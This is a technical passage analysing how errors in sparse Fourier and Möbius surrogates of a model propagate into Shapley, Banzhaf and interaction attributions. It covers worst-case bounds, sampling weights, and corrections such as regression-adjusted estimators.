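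**A set with one player wrong.** If an algorithm decodes {1,2,3} as {1,2}, two errors occur at once. The coefficient of {1,2,3} is missing, and its −1 joins the coefficient of {1,2}, which falls from 2 to 1. The set's size changes from odd to even, so the term drops out of the Shapley values. The pair's interaction falls from 8 to 4. The squared prediction error is twice as large as it would be if the algorithm had found nothing, so a wrong set is worse than a missing one. (The Möbius coefficient of {1,2} happens to stay correct, because moving a coefficient between two sets that both contain {1,2} doesn't change the sum.)

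The effect is different if the algorithm replaces a player instead of dropping one. Decoding {1,2,3} as {1,2,4} keeps the size odd, so players 1 and 2 get their correct Shapley values and the total is still 12. Player 3 gets 2 instead of 2.67, and player 4 gets the remaining 0.67. Checking that the scores sum to f(N) − f(∅) would not reveal this mistake.

### Which errors are likely

The decoder in *SPEX* makes some of these errors much more likely than others. In the standard settings, *SPEX* chooses the masks so that a transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, each containing many coefficients. It does this three times, with a different random grouping of the coefficients each time. It also computes each sum under shifted masks, which flip the signs of some coefficients. Each coefficient's set has its own pattern of flips, so when one large coefficient dominates a sum, the sequence of signs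 identifies that coefficient's set.

Kang and colleagues prove that the basic decoder succeeds if the number of misread signs plus the number of players in the set is at most five. It can therefore find a single player's coefficient despite four misread signs, but a set of five players requires every sign to be right. A refined version that accounts for how clear each sign is can sometimes tolerate more errors. The sets that the method misses will thus tend to be the larger ones. The method can also miss large coefficients that fall into the same sum. With 100 large coefficients, a given one shares its sum with another about a third of the time in any one grouping, and about 3% of the time in all three. Subtracting the coefficients already found then separates many of these.

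A spurious set must pass two checks to be accepted. It must belong to the sum in which the decoder found it, and a set unrelated to the random grouping passes with probability 1/256. The observed values must also correlate strongly enough with the set's sign pattern.

A recovered set should be especially unlikely to be wrong about exactly one player. The masks come from an error-correcting code that can repair five errors, so any two codewords differ in at least 11 positions. Each codeword is a set's membership list followed by its sign pattern. Two sets that differ in one player therefore differ in at least ten signs, out of 27 for a text of 12 to 36 words or 55 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. Kang and colleagues' sparse Möbius algorithm in *Learning to Understand* is more vulnerable to this error. Its basic form uses one measurement per player to determine whether that player belongs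 to a set, so one wrong measurement gives a set with exactly one player wrong.

Estimates of the found coefficients are noisy mainly because other coefficients in the same sum leak into them. Averaging over the shifted observations reduces this leakage. If the signs behaved like independent coin flips, 55 observations would reduce it to 1/√55, or about 13%, of its original size. Combining all the sums and groupings gives a noise variance roughly equal to the variance that the found coefficients leave unexplained, divided by the number of masks. The same formula holds for ordinary averaging over random masks.

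This lets us compare noise with missed coefficients. For film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, *SPEX* used about 43,000 masks and 82 coefficients, and left 29% of the output variance unexplained. By the rule, the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.26% of the output's. The noise in all 82 would then account for about 0.2% of the squared prediction error, and missed coefficients would account for nearly all the rest. The estimate is rough because the real signs are not independent, but the gap is large enough that missed coefficients are very probably the main source of error.

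### When many coefficients are noisy

Suppose every recovered coefficient has an independent error with mean zero and variance τ². Variances of independent errors add, after multiplication by the square of each weight:

| Score | Variance | Standard deviation in the running game |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of i | 4τ² · Σ 1/\|T\|² over recovered odd-sized T that contain i | 2.1τ |
| Banzhaf interaction of S | 4^\|S\| · τ² | 2τ for a player, 4τ for a pair, 8τ for all three |
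| Möbius coefficient of S | 4^\|S\| · τ² · (number of recovered sets that contain S) | 4τ for a player, 5.7τ for a pair, 8τ for all three |

The last column assumes that the algorithm recovered all eight coefficients. The odd-sized sets containing player 1 are {1} and {1,2,3}, so the variance of its Shapley value is 4τ² · (1 + 1/9).

Large sets add little to the variance of a Shapley value because of the factor 1/|T|². For example, if the recovered sets containing a word are the word alone and ten sets of each order from two to five, the standard deviation of its Shapley value is 3.2τ, compared with 2τ for its Banzhaf value and 12.8τ for its Möbius coefficient.

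An error in a set's coefficient affects the Shapley value of every player in the set, so the errors of different players are not independent. This makes comparisons between players more reliable, because the terms for sets containing both players cancel when we subtract one player's Shapley value from the other's. Noise in those coefficients therefore cannot change which of the two ranks higher.

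These formulas don't apply to missed coefficients, because their errors are fixed numbers that can all have the same sign. Suppose a list omits 100 triples that contain a certain word, each with a coefficient of size 0.01. The signs of these coefficients don't affect the prediction error, but they do affect the error in the word's Shapley value. That error is typically 2 · √100 · 0.01/3, or about 0.07, if the signs are random, and 0.67 if they all agree.

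### Does the Möbius form amplify noise?

We can add independent noise of variance σ² to every value of f to test the claim in *SPEX* that the Möbius basis amplifies noise.

A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of all 2^n values, so its noise variance is σ²/2^n. A Möbius coefficient is a signed sum of 2^|S| values, so its noise variance is 2^|S| · σ². In the running game, the noise variance is σ²/8 for F({1,2,3}) and 8σ² for a({1,2,3}). The conversion formula gives the same variance for a(S), because 2^(n−|S|) sets contain S and each Fourier coefficient has variance τ² = σ²/2^n. The claim is therefore correct, and the amplification grows with the order |S|.

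But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the coefficients also have different scales. An AND of k players with weight a has Fourier coefficients of size |a|/2^k. For {1,2,3} in the running game, the Möbius coefficient is 8 with noise of √8 · σ, and the Fourier coefficient is −1 with noise of σ/√8, so both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.8/σ. The Fourier basis does better when there are other players to average over. For an AND of three players in a game of 20, its signal-to-noise ratio is 2^(17/2), or about 360, times that of the Möbius basis.

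*Learning to Understand* nevertheless includes a theorem that guarantees recovery of the Möbius coefficients despite noise. The theorem assumes that the noise enters after the transform and has the same variance in every sum of coefficients. If noise of variance σ² were in the model's outputs instead, transforming 256 outputs would give sums with noise variances between σ² and 256σ². The theorem doesn't cover that case, so it is compatible with the later report by Kang and colleagues that the algorithm fails in practice. The theorem also assumes that all nonzero coefficients have the same magnitude, a condition they attribute to gaps in the underlying theory and consider unnecessary in practice. *Learning to Understand* says that large models will probably require more robustness, because small but nonzero interactions act as noise.

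When the outputs are exact and the game is a sum of a few ANDs, the Möbius basis can be the better choice. Kang and colleagues simulated auctions of 20 items in which bidders' valuations depend on getting complete combinations, such as a takeoff slot and a landing slot. In one type of auction, about 22 Möbius coefficients described a bidder's valuations exactly, while capturing 99% of the spectral energy took about 1,165 Fourier coefficients. With 400 items, the algorithm recovered the valuations perfectly, given enough samples.

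Converting Fourier estimates to Möbius form amplifies their errors too, but the amplified errors mostly cancel when we compute Shapley values. In the first example, the error of 0.3 in F({1,2,3}) changes player 1's four Möbius coefficients by −0.6, 1.2, 1.2 and −2.4. Dividing each change by the size of its set and adding the results gives −0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, the same error as before. For a fifth-order coefficient with error ε, terms whose absolute values add up to 48.4ε cancel to leave an error of size 0.4ε.

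This cancellation requires the complete Möbius list. Deleting small Möbius coefficients for readability before computing Shapley values may leave some of the amplified errors in place and remove those that would have cancelled them. It is safer to compute the Shapley values directly from the Fourier list and shorten the Möbius list only for display.

### The worst case for a mask spectrum

The variance formulas assume independent errors. For the worst case, we instead fix the RMS prediction error δ and choose the coefficient errors ε(T) that maximize the attribution error. Butler and colleagues point out that a surrogate with high faithfulness has accurate coefficients. Parseval's identity bounds each coefficient's error individually, with |ε(T)| ≤ δ for every T. A Banzhaf value depends on one coefficient, so its error is at most 2δ, regardless of the number of players.

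A Shapley value adds up many coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the sum of squares of the first factors times the same for the second. The factors here are 1/|T| and ε(T). Of the sets with k players, C(n−1, k−1) contain i, so if there are no errors above order d,

|error in φ(i)| ≤ 2 · √(Σ C(n−1, k−1)/k²) · δ, summed over odd k up to d.

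For n = 20 and d = 3, the sum is 1 + 171/9 = 20, and the factor in front of δ is 2√20, or about 8.9. With no limit on the order, it is about 105. The factor rises steeply with the number of players:

| Highest order with errors | 20 players | 100 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 46 | 471 |
| 5 | 26 | 777 | about 81,000 |

No smaller factor would work, because the bound is reached when each ε(T) is proportional to 1/|T|. The errors are then small, have the same sign, and occur on a huge number of sets.

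An error on a single mask can produce such a large factor. Suppose a surrogate for 20 players is exact on every mask except the empty one, where its output is wrong by x. The RMS error over all 2^20 masks is only x/1,024. But the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/20 to the step from the empty set to {i}, so every player's score is off by x/20, which is 51 times the RMS error. The exact match that OddSHAP imposes on the empty and full sets rules out this particular error.

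Möbius coefficients are even more exposed, as the corresponding factors for 20 players show:

| Score | Errors up to order 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 8.9 | 105 |
| Banzhaf interaction of a pair | 4 | 4 |
| Möbius coefficient of a player | 28 | 1,448 |
| Möbius coefficient of a pair | 17 | 2,048 |

Typical errors are far below these limits. A game with 20 players has 1,351 coefficients up to order three. If each has an independent error of variance τ², the RMS prediction error is about 37τ, while the standard deviation of a Shapley value is 8.9τ, or 0.24 times the prediction error. The worst case is 37 times this standard deviation, because it requires all the errors to shift the Shapley value in the same direction. A guarantee based only on δ must cover this case, even if it is unlikely in practice.

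### Input spectra average out their errors

An input spectrum explains many inputs, and an error that raises a score for one input lowers it for another. With uniform averaging over the missing features, an error ε(T) in the coefficient H(T) changes the Shapley value of i by ε(T)χ_T(x)/|T|. The sign depends on the input x. When we square the total error and average over all inputs, the products of different parity functions average to zero, which leaves

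mean squared error in φ(i) = Σ ε(T)²/|T|², summed over all T that contain i.

The mean squared prediction error is Σ ε(T)² over all T, which is at least as large as the mean squared error of any single feature's attribution. Summed over all features, the mean squared attribution error is Σ ε(T)²/|T| over nonempty T, so this total is also no larger than the mean squared prediction error.

If the method misses H({1,2}) = −1 in the protein example, every prediction is off by 1. The double mutant's Shapley values change from 1.5 and −0.5 to 2 and 0, so each is off by 0.5, and the errors for the other three proteins are the same size. The mean squared error is 0.25 for each mutation's Shapley value, compared with 1 for the predictions.

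The guarantee bounds the average error over inputs, and the error on an individual input can be much larger. For a single input with 20 binary features, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a worst-case factor of about 5 if only coefficients up to order three have errors, and about 75 if coefficients of any order can have them. Errors this large can occur on only a few inputs, because otherwise the average would exceed its bound.

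A fixed baseline also gives a bound of this kind if we average over baselines as well as inputs. When inputs and baselines are uniformly random and independent, the same calculation gives a mean squared Shapley error of at most twice the mean squared prediction error. The factor of two arises because a first-order term contributes the difference between two outputs, each with its own error. A mask spectrum describes one input with one replacement for each removed player, so there are no other inputs or baselines to average over.

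### The general stability theorem

*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* extends the worst-case bound to features with any finite number of values. The theorem assumes that the features are independent and that each feature i has a distribution μ_i that gives every value positive probability. The product of these distributions is the input distribution μ, and the value function f(S) averages the model's output over missing features drawn from μ.

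The basis generalizes the parity functions. Each feature gets the constant function 1 and further functions that average to zero under μ_i and are orthonormal to each other. Multiplying one function per feature gives a basis function Ψ_k for the whole input. Let d(k) be the number of features whose function in Ψ_k is not the constant, and ĥ(k) the model's coefficient. The first part of the theorem gives the Shapley values for an input x*:

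φ(i) = Σ ĥ(k)Ψ_k(x*)/d(k), summed over all k whose function for feature i is not constant.

For uniform binary features, this is the uniform-averaging formula from before, and the same proof works here.

The second part concerns a model that keeps some coefficients and drops the rest. Let r be the dropped part and ‖r‖ its RMS size on inputs drawn from μ. Then

|error in φ(i)| ≤ √(Σ w_k²) · ‖r‖, where w_k = |Ψ_k(x*)|/d(k),

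with the sum over all dropped k that involve feature i. The proof again combines linearity, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and Parseval's identity.

The theorem assumes that the retained coefficients are exact, but the same argument works for any approximation if r includes the errors in the retained coefficients and the sum runs over every k with an error. The bound then also covers noisy and spurious coefficients.

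The paper describes the map from models to attributions as Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a small change in the model produces at most a proportionally small change in the scores. This is true, but the constant can be very large, and it depends on the input. For one feature, the squares of all the basis functions at a value v, including the constant, add up to 1/μ_i(v). If we allow errors in every coefficient, the constant is therefore the square root of

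Σ (1/|T|²) · Π (1/μ_j(x*_j) − 1), summed over all T that contain i, with the product over the features j in T.

For uniform binary features, every factor in the product is 1, which gives the factors of about 5 and 75 above. Rare values make the product much larger. For a binary feature that equals 1 in 1% of inputs, the nonconstant basis function is about 10 in absolute value for those inputs and 0.1 for the others. The same error in its coefficient therefore changes the scores of the rare inputs about a hundred times as much. The constant grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the assumption that every value has positive probability is needed.

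On average, the constant is much better. Squaring the Shapley error and averaging over inputs drawn from μ gives Σ ε(k)²/d(k)², as in the binary case, so the mean squared Shapley error never exceeds the mean squared prediction error. This is the more useful guarantee for someone who explains many inputs. The paper doesn't state it, but it follows from the first part of the theorem.

The independence assumption can make the bound weak for real data. The paper's test uses a neural network that predicts strokes from the records of 4,795 patients. In the youngest age groups, age almost determines whether someone has ever married, but independent sampling would ignore this relationship and produce many married children. The theorem remains valid because it concerns scores defined by μ, but ‖r‖ also includes errors on these unrealistic patients. A surrogate that predicts real patients well may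 therefore have a large ‖r‖, which would weaken the bound.

The paper compares the resulting scores with KernelSHAP's, finds similar feature rankings in most age groups, and takes this as confirmation of the theorem. The similarity supports the surrogate but doesn't test the bound, which would also hold if the rankings were completely different and ‖r‖ were correspondingly large.

An appendix claims a similar result for continuous features, with an error that shrinks as the approximation keeps more frequencies. Its proof seems to have a gap, because it treats every term of the Shapley formula as stable under small average errors, but one of those terms is the model's output at x*. With continuous inputs, a model can change greatly in a tiny region around x* while its average error stays close to zero. This can't happen with discrete inputs, since x* then has positive probability.

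Two further results in the paper apply to random models instead of a fixed one. In the first, the model is drawn from a Gaussian process, the distribution that a very wide network with random initial weights approaches. If the coefficients are independent with variances s_k, the expected error in φ(i) is at most √(Σ w_k²) · √(Σ s_k), with both sums over the dropped terms. The second result covers networks of finite width by adding a term for their distance from the Gaussian process. Both results bound the average error over random networks, so they give no guarantee for a particular trained network.

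The first bound is also looser than necessary. If the dropped coefficients are independent, their variances add, and the expected error is at most √(Σ w_k² s_k). Suppose we drop all 1,140 triples, each with variance s, from a model with 20 uniform binary features. The published bound is about 147√s, while adding the variances gives about 4.4√s.

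## Does a surrogate that predicts well give the right attributions?

A surrogate can predict a model's masked outputs almost perfectly and still give wrong Shapley values, because its accuracy is usually measured on masks that have little weight in the Shapley formula. Conversely, exact Shapley values can be poor predictors of the masked outputs.

### Uniform masks and Shapley weights

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness (R²) on 10,000 uniformly random masks per input. Such masks keep about half the players. With 1,000 players, the number kept has a standard deviation of about 16, so almost every mask keeps between 450 and 550.

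The regression in OddSHAP, which preserves the Shapley values, weights the masks differently. Besides matching f exactly on the empty and full sets, it gives the sets of size k a total weight proportional to 1/(k(n−k)). For 20 players, the two weightings compare as follows:

| Players kept | Share of uniform masks | Share of Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 19 | 0.004% | 30% |
| 2, 3, 17 or 18 | 0.25% | 27% |
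| 4–6 or 14–16 | 11% | 23% |
| 7–13 | 88% | 21% |

Sets with at most three players present or at most three missing have more than half of the Shapley weight, but only about 26 of 10,000 test masks will be of this kind.

An error on the full set distorts the attributions as much as the error on the empty set in the previous section. If a surrogate for 20 players is exact except on the full set, where its output is 1 too high, its mean squared error is only about 0.000001, but each Shapley value is 0.05 too high and their sum is 1 too high. Each Banzhaf value is only about 0.000002 too high.

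The same error on a different mask gives the same mean squared error but changes the Shapley values differently. An error of 1 on a mask that keeps k of the n players raises the Shapley value of each kept player by 1/(k·C(n,k)) and lowers that of each removed player by 1/((n−k)·C(n,k)). With 20 players, if the mask removes only player j, then j's value falls by 0.05 and the other 19 values rise by 0.0026 each. If the mask keeps ten players, every value changes by about 0.0000005, which is 92,000 times smaller than the change of 0.05.

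Although an error on the full set shifts all players' attributions equally and preserves their ranking, an error on a set with one player missing can change the ranking.

### A check that takes two model runs

The conversion formulas give the exact Shapley values of the surrogate f̂, so the scores sum to f̂(N) − f̂(∅), whether or not this matches the model. Running the model on the full and empty sets gives the gap

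D = [f(N) − f(∅)] − [f̂(N) − f̂(∅)].

The scores sum to D less than the correct total, so at least one of the n scores is off by at least |D|/n.

This check is especially useful for long inputs. With 1,000 players, the full set is about 32 standard deviations larger than the average random mask, so f̂(N) is an extrapolation, even though f(N) is the output the user wants to explain.

Adding D/n to every score gives the scores the correct sum. This has the same effect as correcting the surrogate's outputs on the empty and full sets, and it lowers the sum of squared errors in the scores by D²/n. In the running game, the surrogate with four coefficients gives Shapley values of 4, 4 and 0, so D = 12 − 8 = 4. Adding 4/3 to each gives 16/3, 16/3 and 4/3, compared with the correct 14/3, 14/3 and 8/3. The sum of squared errors falls from 8 to 8/3, but player 3's score is still half the correct value.

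A gap of zero doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because errors in them can cancel. The error on the mask without player j lowers player j's score by 0.05 and raises each of the other 19 scores by 0.0026, which leaves the sum unchanged. Also running the model on each player alone and with each player removed makes the check more thorough. For 20 players this takes 40 more runs and covers 30% of the Shapley weight.

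### Fourier coefficients under the Shapley weighting

In *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem*, De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018) study how to design a weighted voting system in which each voter has a chosen Shapley value. The corresponding problem for Banzhaf values uses first-order Fourier coefficients, which are averages over uniformly random sets. To treat Shapley values similarly, they replace the uniform distribution with μ, which draws a size k between 1 and n−1 with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n−k), and then a random set of that size. Since 1/k + 1/(n−k) = n/(k(n−k)), this is the weighting in the table above.

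Let x_i be +1 if player i is present and −1 if not, and let c(i) be the average of f(S)·x_i under μ. Write c̄ for the average of the c(i) over all players, and Λ for 2 · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n−1)). Then

φ(i) = (f(N) − f(∅))/n + (Λ/2) · (c(i) − c̄).

The Shapley values now depend only on n first-order averages and the outputs on the empty and full sets, whereas under the uniform distribution they depend on coefficients of every odd order.

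In the running game, Λ = 3 and μ gives each of the six intermediate sets a probability of 1/6. Of these, only {1,2} has a nonzero output, so c(1) = c(2) = 4/6 and c(3) = −4/6, and their average is 2/9. Player 3's Shapley value is 12/3 + (3/2) · (−2/3 − 2/9) = 8/3, as before.

The drawback of μ is that the variables x_i are no longer orthogonal. For two different players, the average of x_i·x_j is 0 under the uniform distribution but 1 − 4/Λ under μ, which is 0.44 for 20 players and 0.73 for 1,000. This is because μ puts most of its probability on sets that contain nearly all players or nearly none. Each c(i) therefore also includes effects of other players, and subtracting c̄ is part of the correction for this.

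De and colleagues restore orthogonality among the first-order functions by replacing x_i with L_i = α(x_1 + ... + x_n) + βx_i, for suitable constants α and β. They don't need the higher orders, and the ordinary parity functions remain correlated under μ. So, as with Faith-Shap, dropping a term changes the best values of the others, and the sum of squared coefficients no longer equals the average squared output. The sparse-transform algorithms and the simple cut-off rules from earlier sections rely on that equality and on coefficients that stay the same when other terms are dropped.

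Their analysis also suggests a better accuracy test. They bound the distance between two functions' Shapley values by the distance between their first-order coefficients under μ, plus a term for the two extreme sets. If the surrogate is exact on those two sets, this term vanishes, and Bessel's inequality (the version of Parseval's identity for an incomplete basis) gives

√(Σ (φ̂(i) − φ(i))²) ≤ √Λ · δ,

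where φ̂(i) is the surrogate's Shapley value and δ is its root-mean-square (RMS) error on masks drawn from μ. For 20 players, √Λ is about 2.7, and for 1,000 players it is still only 3.9. The corresponding worst-case factor for uniform masks was 105 for a single score in a game of 20 players. So anyone who wants Shapley values from a surrogate should test it on masks drawn from μ, as well as on uniform ones.

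### Exact Shapley values that predict badly

Kang and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, using single-word scores to predict the outputs on random masks. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, Shapley values had an R² of −17.31, compared with 0.59 for Banzhaf values and 0.71 for *SPEX*. The squared error for Shapley values was therefore about 18 times that of always predicting the average output.

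Exact Shapley values can predict a game's outputs poorly, so a poor fit doesn't show that they were computed incorrectly. In the running game, adding the exact Shapley values of the players present to f(∅) gives predictions of 14/3, 22/3 and 28/3 for {1}, {1,3} and {1,2}, while the true outputs are 0, 0 and 4. Over all eight sets, these predictions have an R² of −0.46, compared with 0.56 for the exact Banzhaf values with the best-fitting constant.

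Most of the difference comes from the constant. By efficiency, the additive prediction must equal f(∅) = 0 with no players and f(N) = 12 with all of them, so its average over all masks is 6, while the average output is 2. If we lower the constant by 4 and keep the Shapley values, R² rises to 0.54, almost the same as for the Banzhaf values. R² can therefore be far below zero because the constant is wrong, even when the differences between players are informative. This may explain much of the result for long reviews, but Kang and colleagues don't report R² with a refitted constant.

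Kang and colleagues say this is because Shapley values are meant to sum to the unmasked output, not to predict masked ones. As with Faith-Banzhaf, the comparison also favours Banzhaf values, which are fitted to the kind of masks used for testing. Some of the −17.31 may be sampling error, because Kang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values with KernelSHAP. Sampling error should be small for the shortest reviews, of 8 to 15 words, because most of them have fewer possible masks than the budget allowed. Shapley values still scored only 0.62 on these reviews, compared with 0.84 for Banzhaf values.

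*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) presents a theorem that explanations based on removing features cannot be interpretable, efficient and consistent at the same time. Three scores for the running game are easy to read and can be made to sum to 12, but we need interaction terms to match the outputs on all the other sets as well.

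### Correcting the surrogate

The remedy that takes the least computation is to make the surrogate match the model on the empty and full sets. We can apply this correction to the scores after the conversion, as shown above. Correcting the coefficients is less convenient, because changing the output on a single mask slightly changes all 2^n coefficients. OddSHAP instead imposes the match as a constraint when it fits its regression. A constrained fit will usually predict random masks slightly less well.

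A second option is to draw the training masks from μ or a similar distribution. Fumagalli and colleagues give every set size the same probability in their experiments. The training data then include many nearly full and nearly empty masks, but the coefficients have to be estimated by regression rather than by simple averages. The algebraic mask patterns of *SPEX* no longer apply, and fewer masks have the middle sizes that matter most for Banzhaf values.

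Reweighting uniformly drawn masks is not a good substitute. With 20 players, a sample of 10,000 such masks has about a two-in-three chance of containing no set of 1 or 19 players. Those sets carry 30% of the Shapley weight, and reweighting can't account for them if none were sampled.

The third option keeps the surrogate and adds an estimate of the residual game's Shapley values to its scores. ProxySHAP's correction extends this method, which Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, introduced for single players. They sample masks S from a known distribution with probabilities P(S), run the model, and average

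[f(S) − f̂(S)] · w_i(S) / P(S),

where w_i(S) is the weight of f(S) in player i's Shapley value: p(|S|−1) if i is in S and −p(|S|) if not.

In the running game, the surrogate with four coefficients outputs 8 on {1,2} and on the full set, and 0 elsewhere. The residual f − f̂ is −4 on {1,2}, 4 on the full set and 0 on the other six sets. Player 3's Shapley value in this residual game is (−1/3) · (−4) + (1/3) · 4 = 8/3. Adding this to the surrogate's score of 0 for player 3 gives 8/3, which is player 3's Shapley value in f.

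The correction is noisy when estimated from a sample of masks, but the noise depends on the squared residual instead of the squared output. If all set sizes are equally likely, the variance per mask for player 3 is 21 with the surrogate and 78 without it. This surrogate captures 75% of the output's variance on uniform masks, and a better one would reduce the noise further.

The masks used for the correction should be separate from those used to fit the surrogate. Boosted trees fit their training masks too closely, so the residuals there are too small and the corrected scores stay too close to the surrogate's. Witter and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They divide the masks into parts, fit a surrogate on all but one part, estimate the residual on the part left out, and repeat for each part. The average of the results is unbiased over the random choice of masks. They prove an error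 bound with a number of masks proportional to n.

Across eight datasets, they report errors up to 11 times lower than those of permutation sampling, which averages marginal contributions over random orders of the players. They also report errors up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. With few masks, however, the tree version does worse than KernelSHAP because the trees fit poorly.

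In the OddSHAP benchmark, RegressionMSR applies this correction to the trees. It lowered their average error on all eight value functions, by factors between 1.4 and 12, with the largest reduction for DistilBERT. The benchmark used the same masks to fit and correct the trees, so the correction can help even without cross-fitting.

Any surrogate whose Shapley values are easy to compute, including a list of Fourier coefficients, can be corrected in this way. But the masks that produced the list may not be suitable. If they were drawn uniformly and there are 20 players, the full set appears about once in a million draws, and its residual is then multiplied by 52,429. The estimate is unbiased but useless in practice, so the correction needs new model runs on masks of more varied sizes. Each correction also applies to only one input, which removes much of the advantage of a reusable spectrum like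 SHAP zero's. The correction changes only the scores, so the stored coefficients remain as inaccurate as before. Pair scores would need their own, noisier correction, as Thies and colleagues found.

The old masks are suitable for Banzhaf values. Under uniform sampling, the factor w_i(S)/P(S) is 2 or −2 for every mask, so no rare mask dominates the estimate.

### The case for Banzhaf values

We can choose a score that is less sensitive to errors on extreme sets instead of correcting the Shapley values. Wang and Jia (2022) argue for this in *Data Banzhaf* for data valuation, where the players are training examples and f(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S. Training is random, so two runs on the same S give different values of f(S).

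CIFAR-10 images were scored in five runs that differed only in the random seed for training. The rank correlation of the Shapley values between runs averaged about 0.04, so the ranking from one run barely helped predict the ranking from another. For leave-one-out scores, f(N) − f(N∖{i}), the correlation was about 0.001. The scores of mislabelled and correctly labelled images overlapped heavily.

To compare scoring rules, Wang and Jia define a safety margin. Suppose that, for every set size, adding player i to a set of the other players raises f by at least τ more on average than adding player j. A scoring rule's safety margin is the size of the smallest change to f that can reverse its ranking of i and j. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, which are the scoring rules that satisfy Shapley's axioms except possibly efficiency.

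The definition covers any change to f, including a surrogate's errors. For 20 players, a surrogate's RMS error over all masks must be at least 0.35τ to reverse the Banzhaf order of two such players, but an error of 0.009τ can reverse their Shapley order, and 0.0007τ can reverse their leave-one-out order. The Banzhaf threshold is the same for any number of players. High accuracy on uniform masks therefore supports a Banzhaf ranking much more strongly than a Shapley ranking.

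These are worst cases, but random noise has a similar effect. Suppose each of the 2^20 outputs has independent noise with standard deviation σ. A Shapley value computed from all of them has noise with standard deviation 0.10σ, compared with 0.002σ for a Banzhaf value. About 94% of the noise variance in φ(i) comes from four outputs: those for the full set, the empty set, player i alone and everyone except i.

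Because of this concentration, we can also keep the Shapley value by repeating only the runs on the extreme sets. Averaging ten runs for each of the 42 extreme sets would take 378 extra runs and reduce the noise from 0.10σ to 0.04σ. Wang and Jia consider repeated training but object to the computation it requires, which is a serious problem with 50,000 training images and a network to train in each run. A run takes much less computation when the players are words or attention heads, and a fixed model usually gives the same output for the same mask, so there may be no random noise to remove.

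The main objection to Banzhaf values is that they don't satisfy efficiency. Wang and Jia reply that efficiency matters little in machine learning, because f is rarely an amount of money to be divided and many applications use only the ranking. Their reply is convincing for finding mislabelled images, but less so when the scores are supposed to account for a particular output, since Banzhaf values can leave most of that output unexplained.

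Suppose a model's output f is 1 if ten key words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512, so the Banzhaf values sum to about 2% of the output. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would recover the Shapley values here, but the scaling factor differs between games, so the rescaled scores are no longer linear in f. The Banzhaf values are small because a random mask almost never keeps all ten words. For the same reason, a surrogate that always predicts 0 has an RMS error of only 0.03 on uniform masks, even though it is wrong on the unmasked input, which is the one the user asked about.
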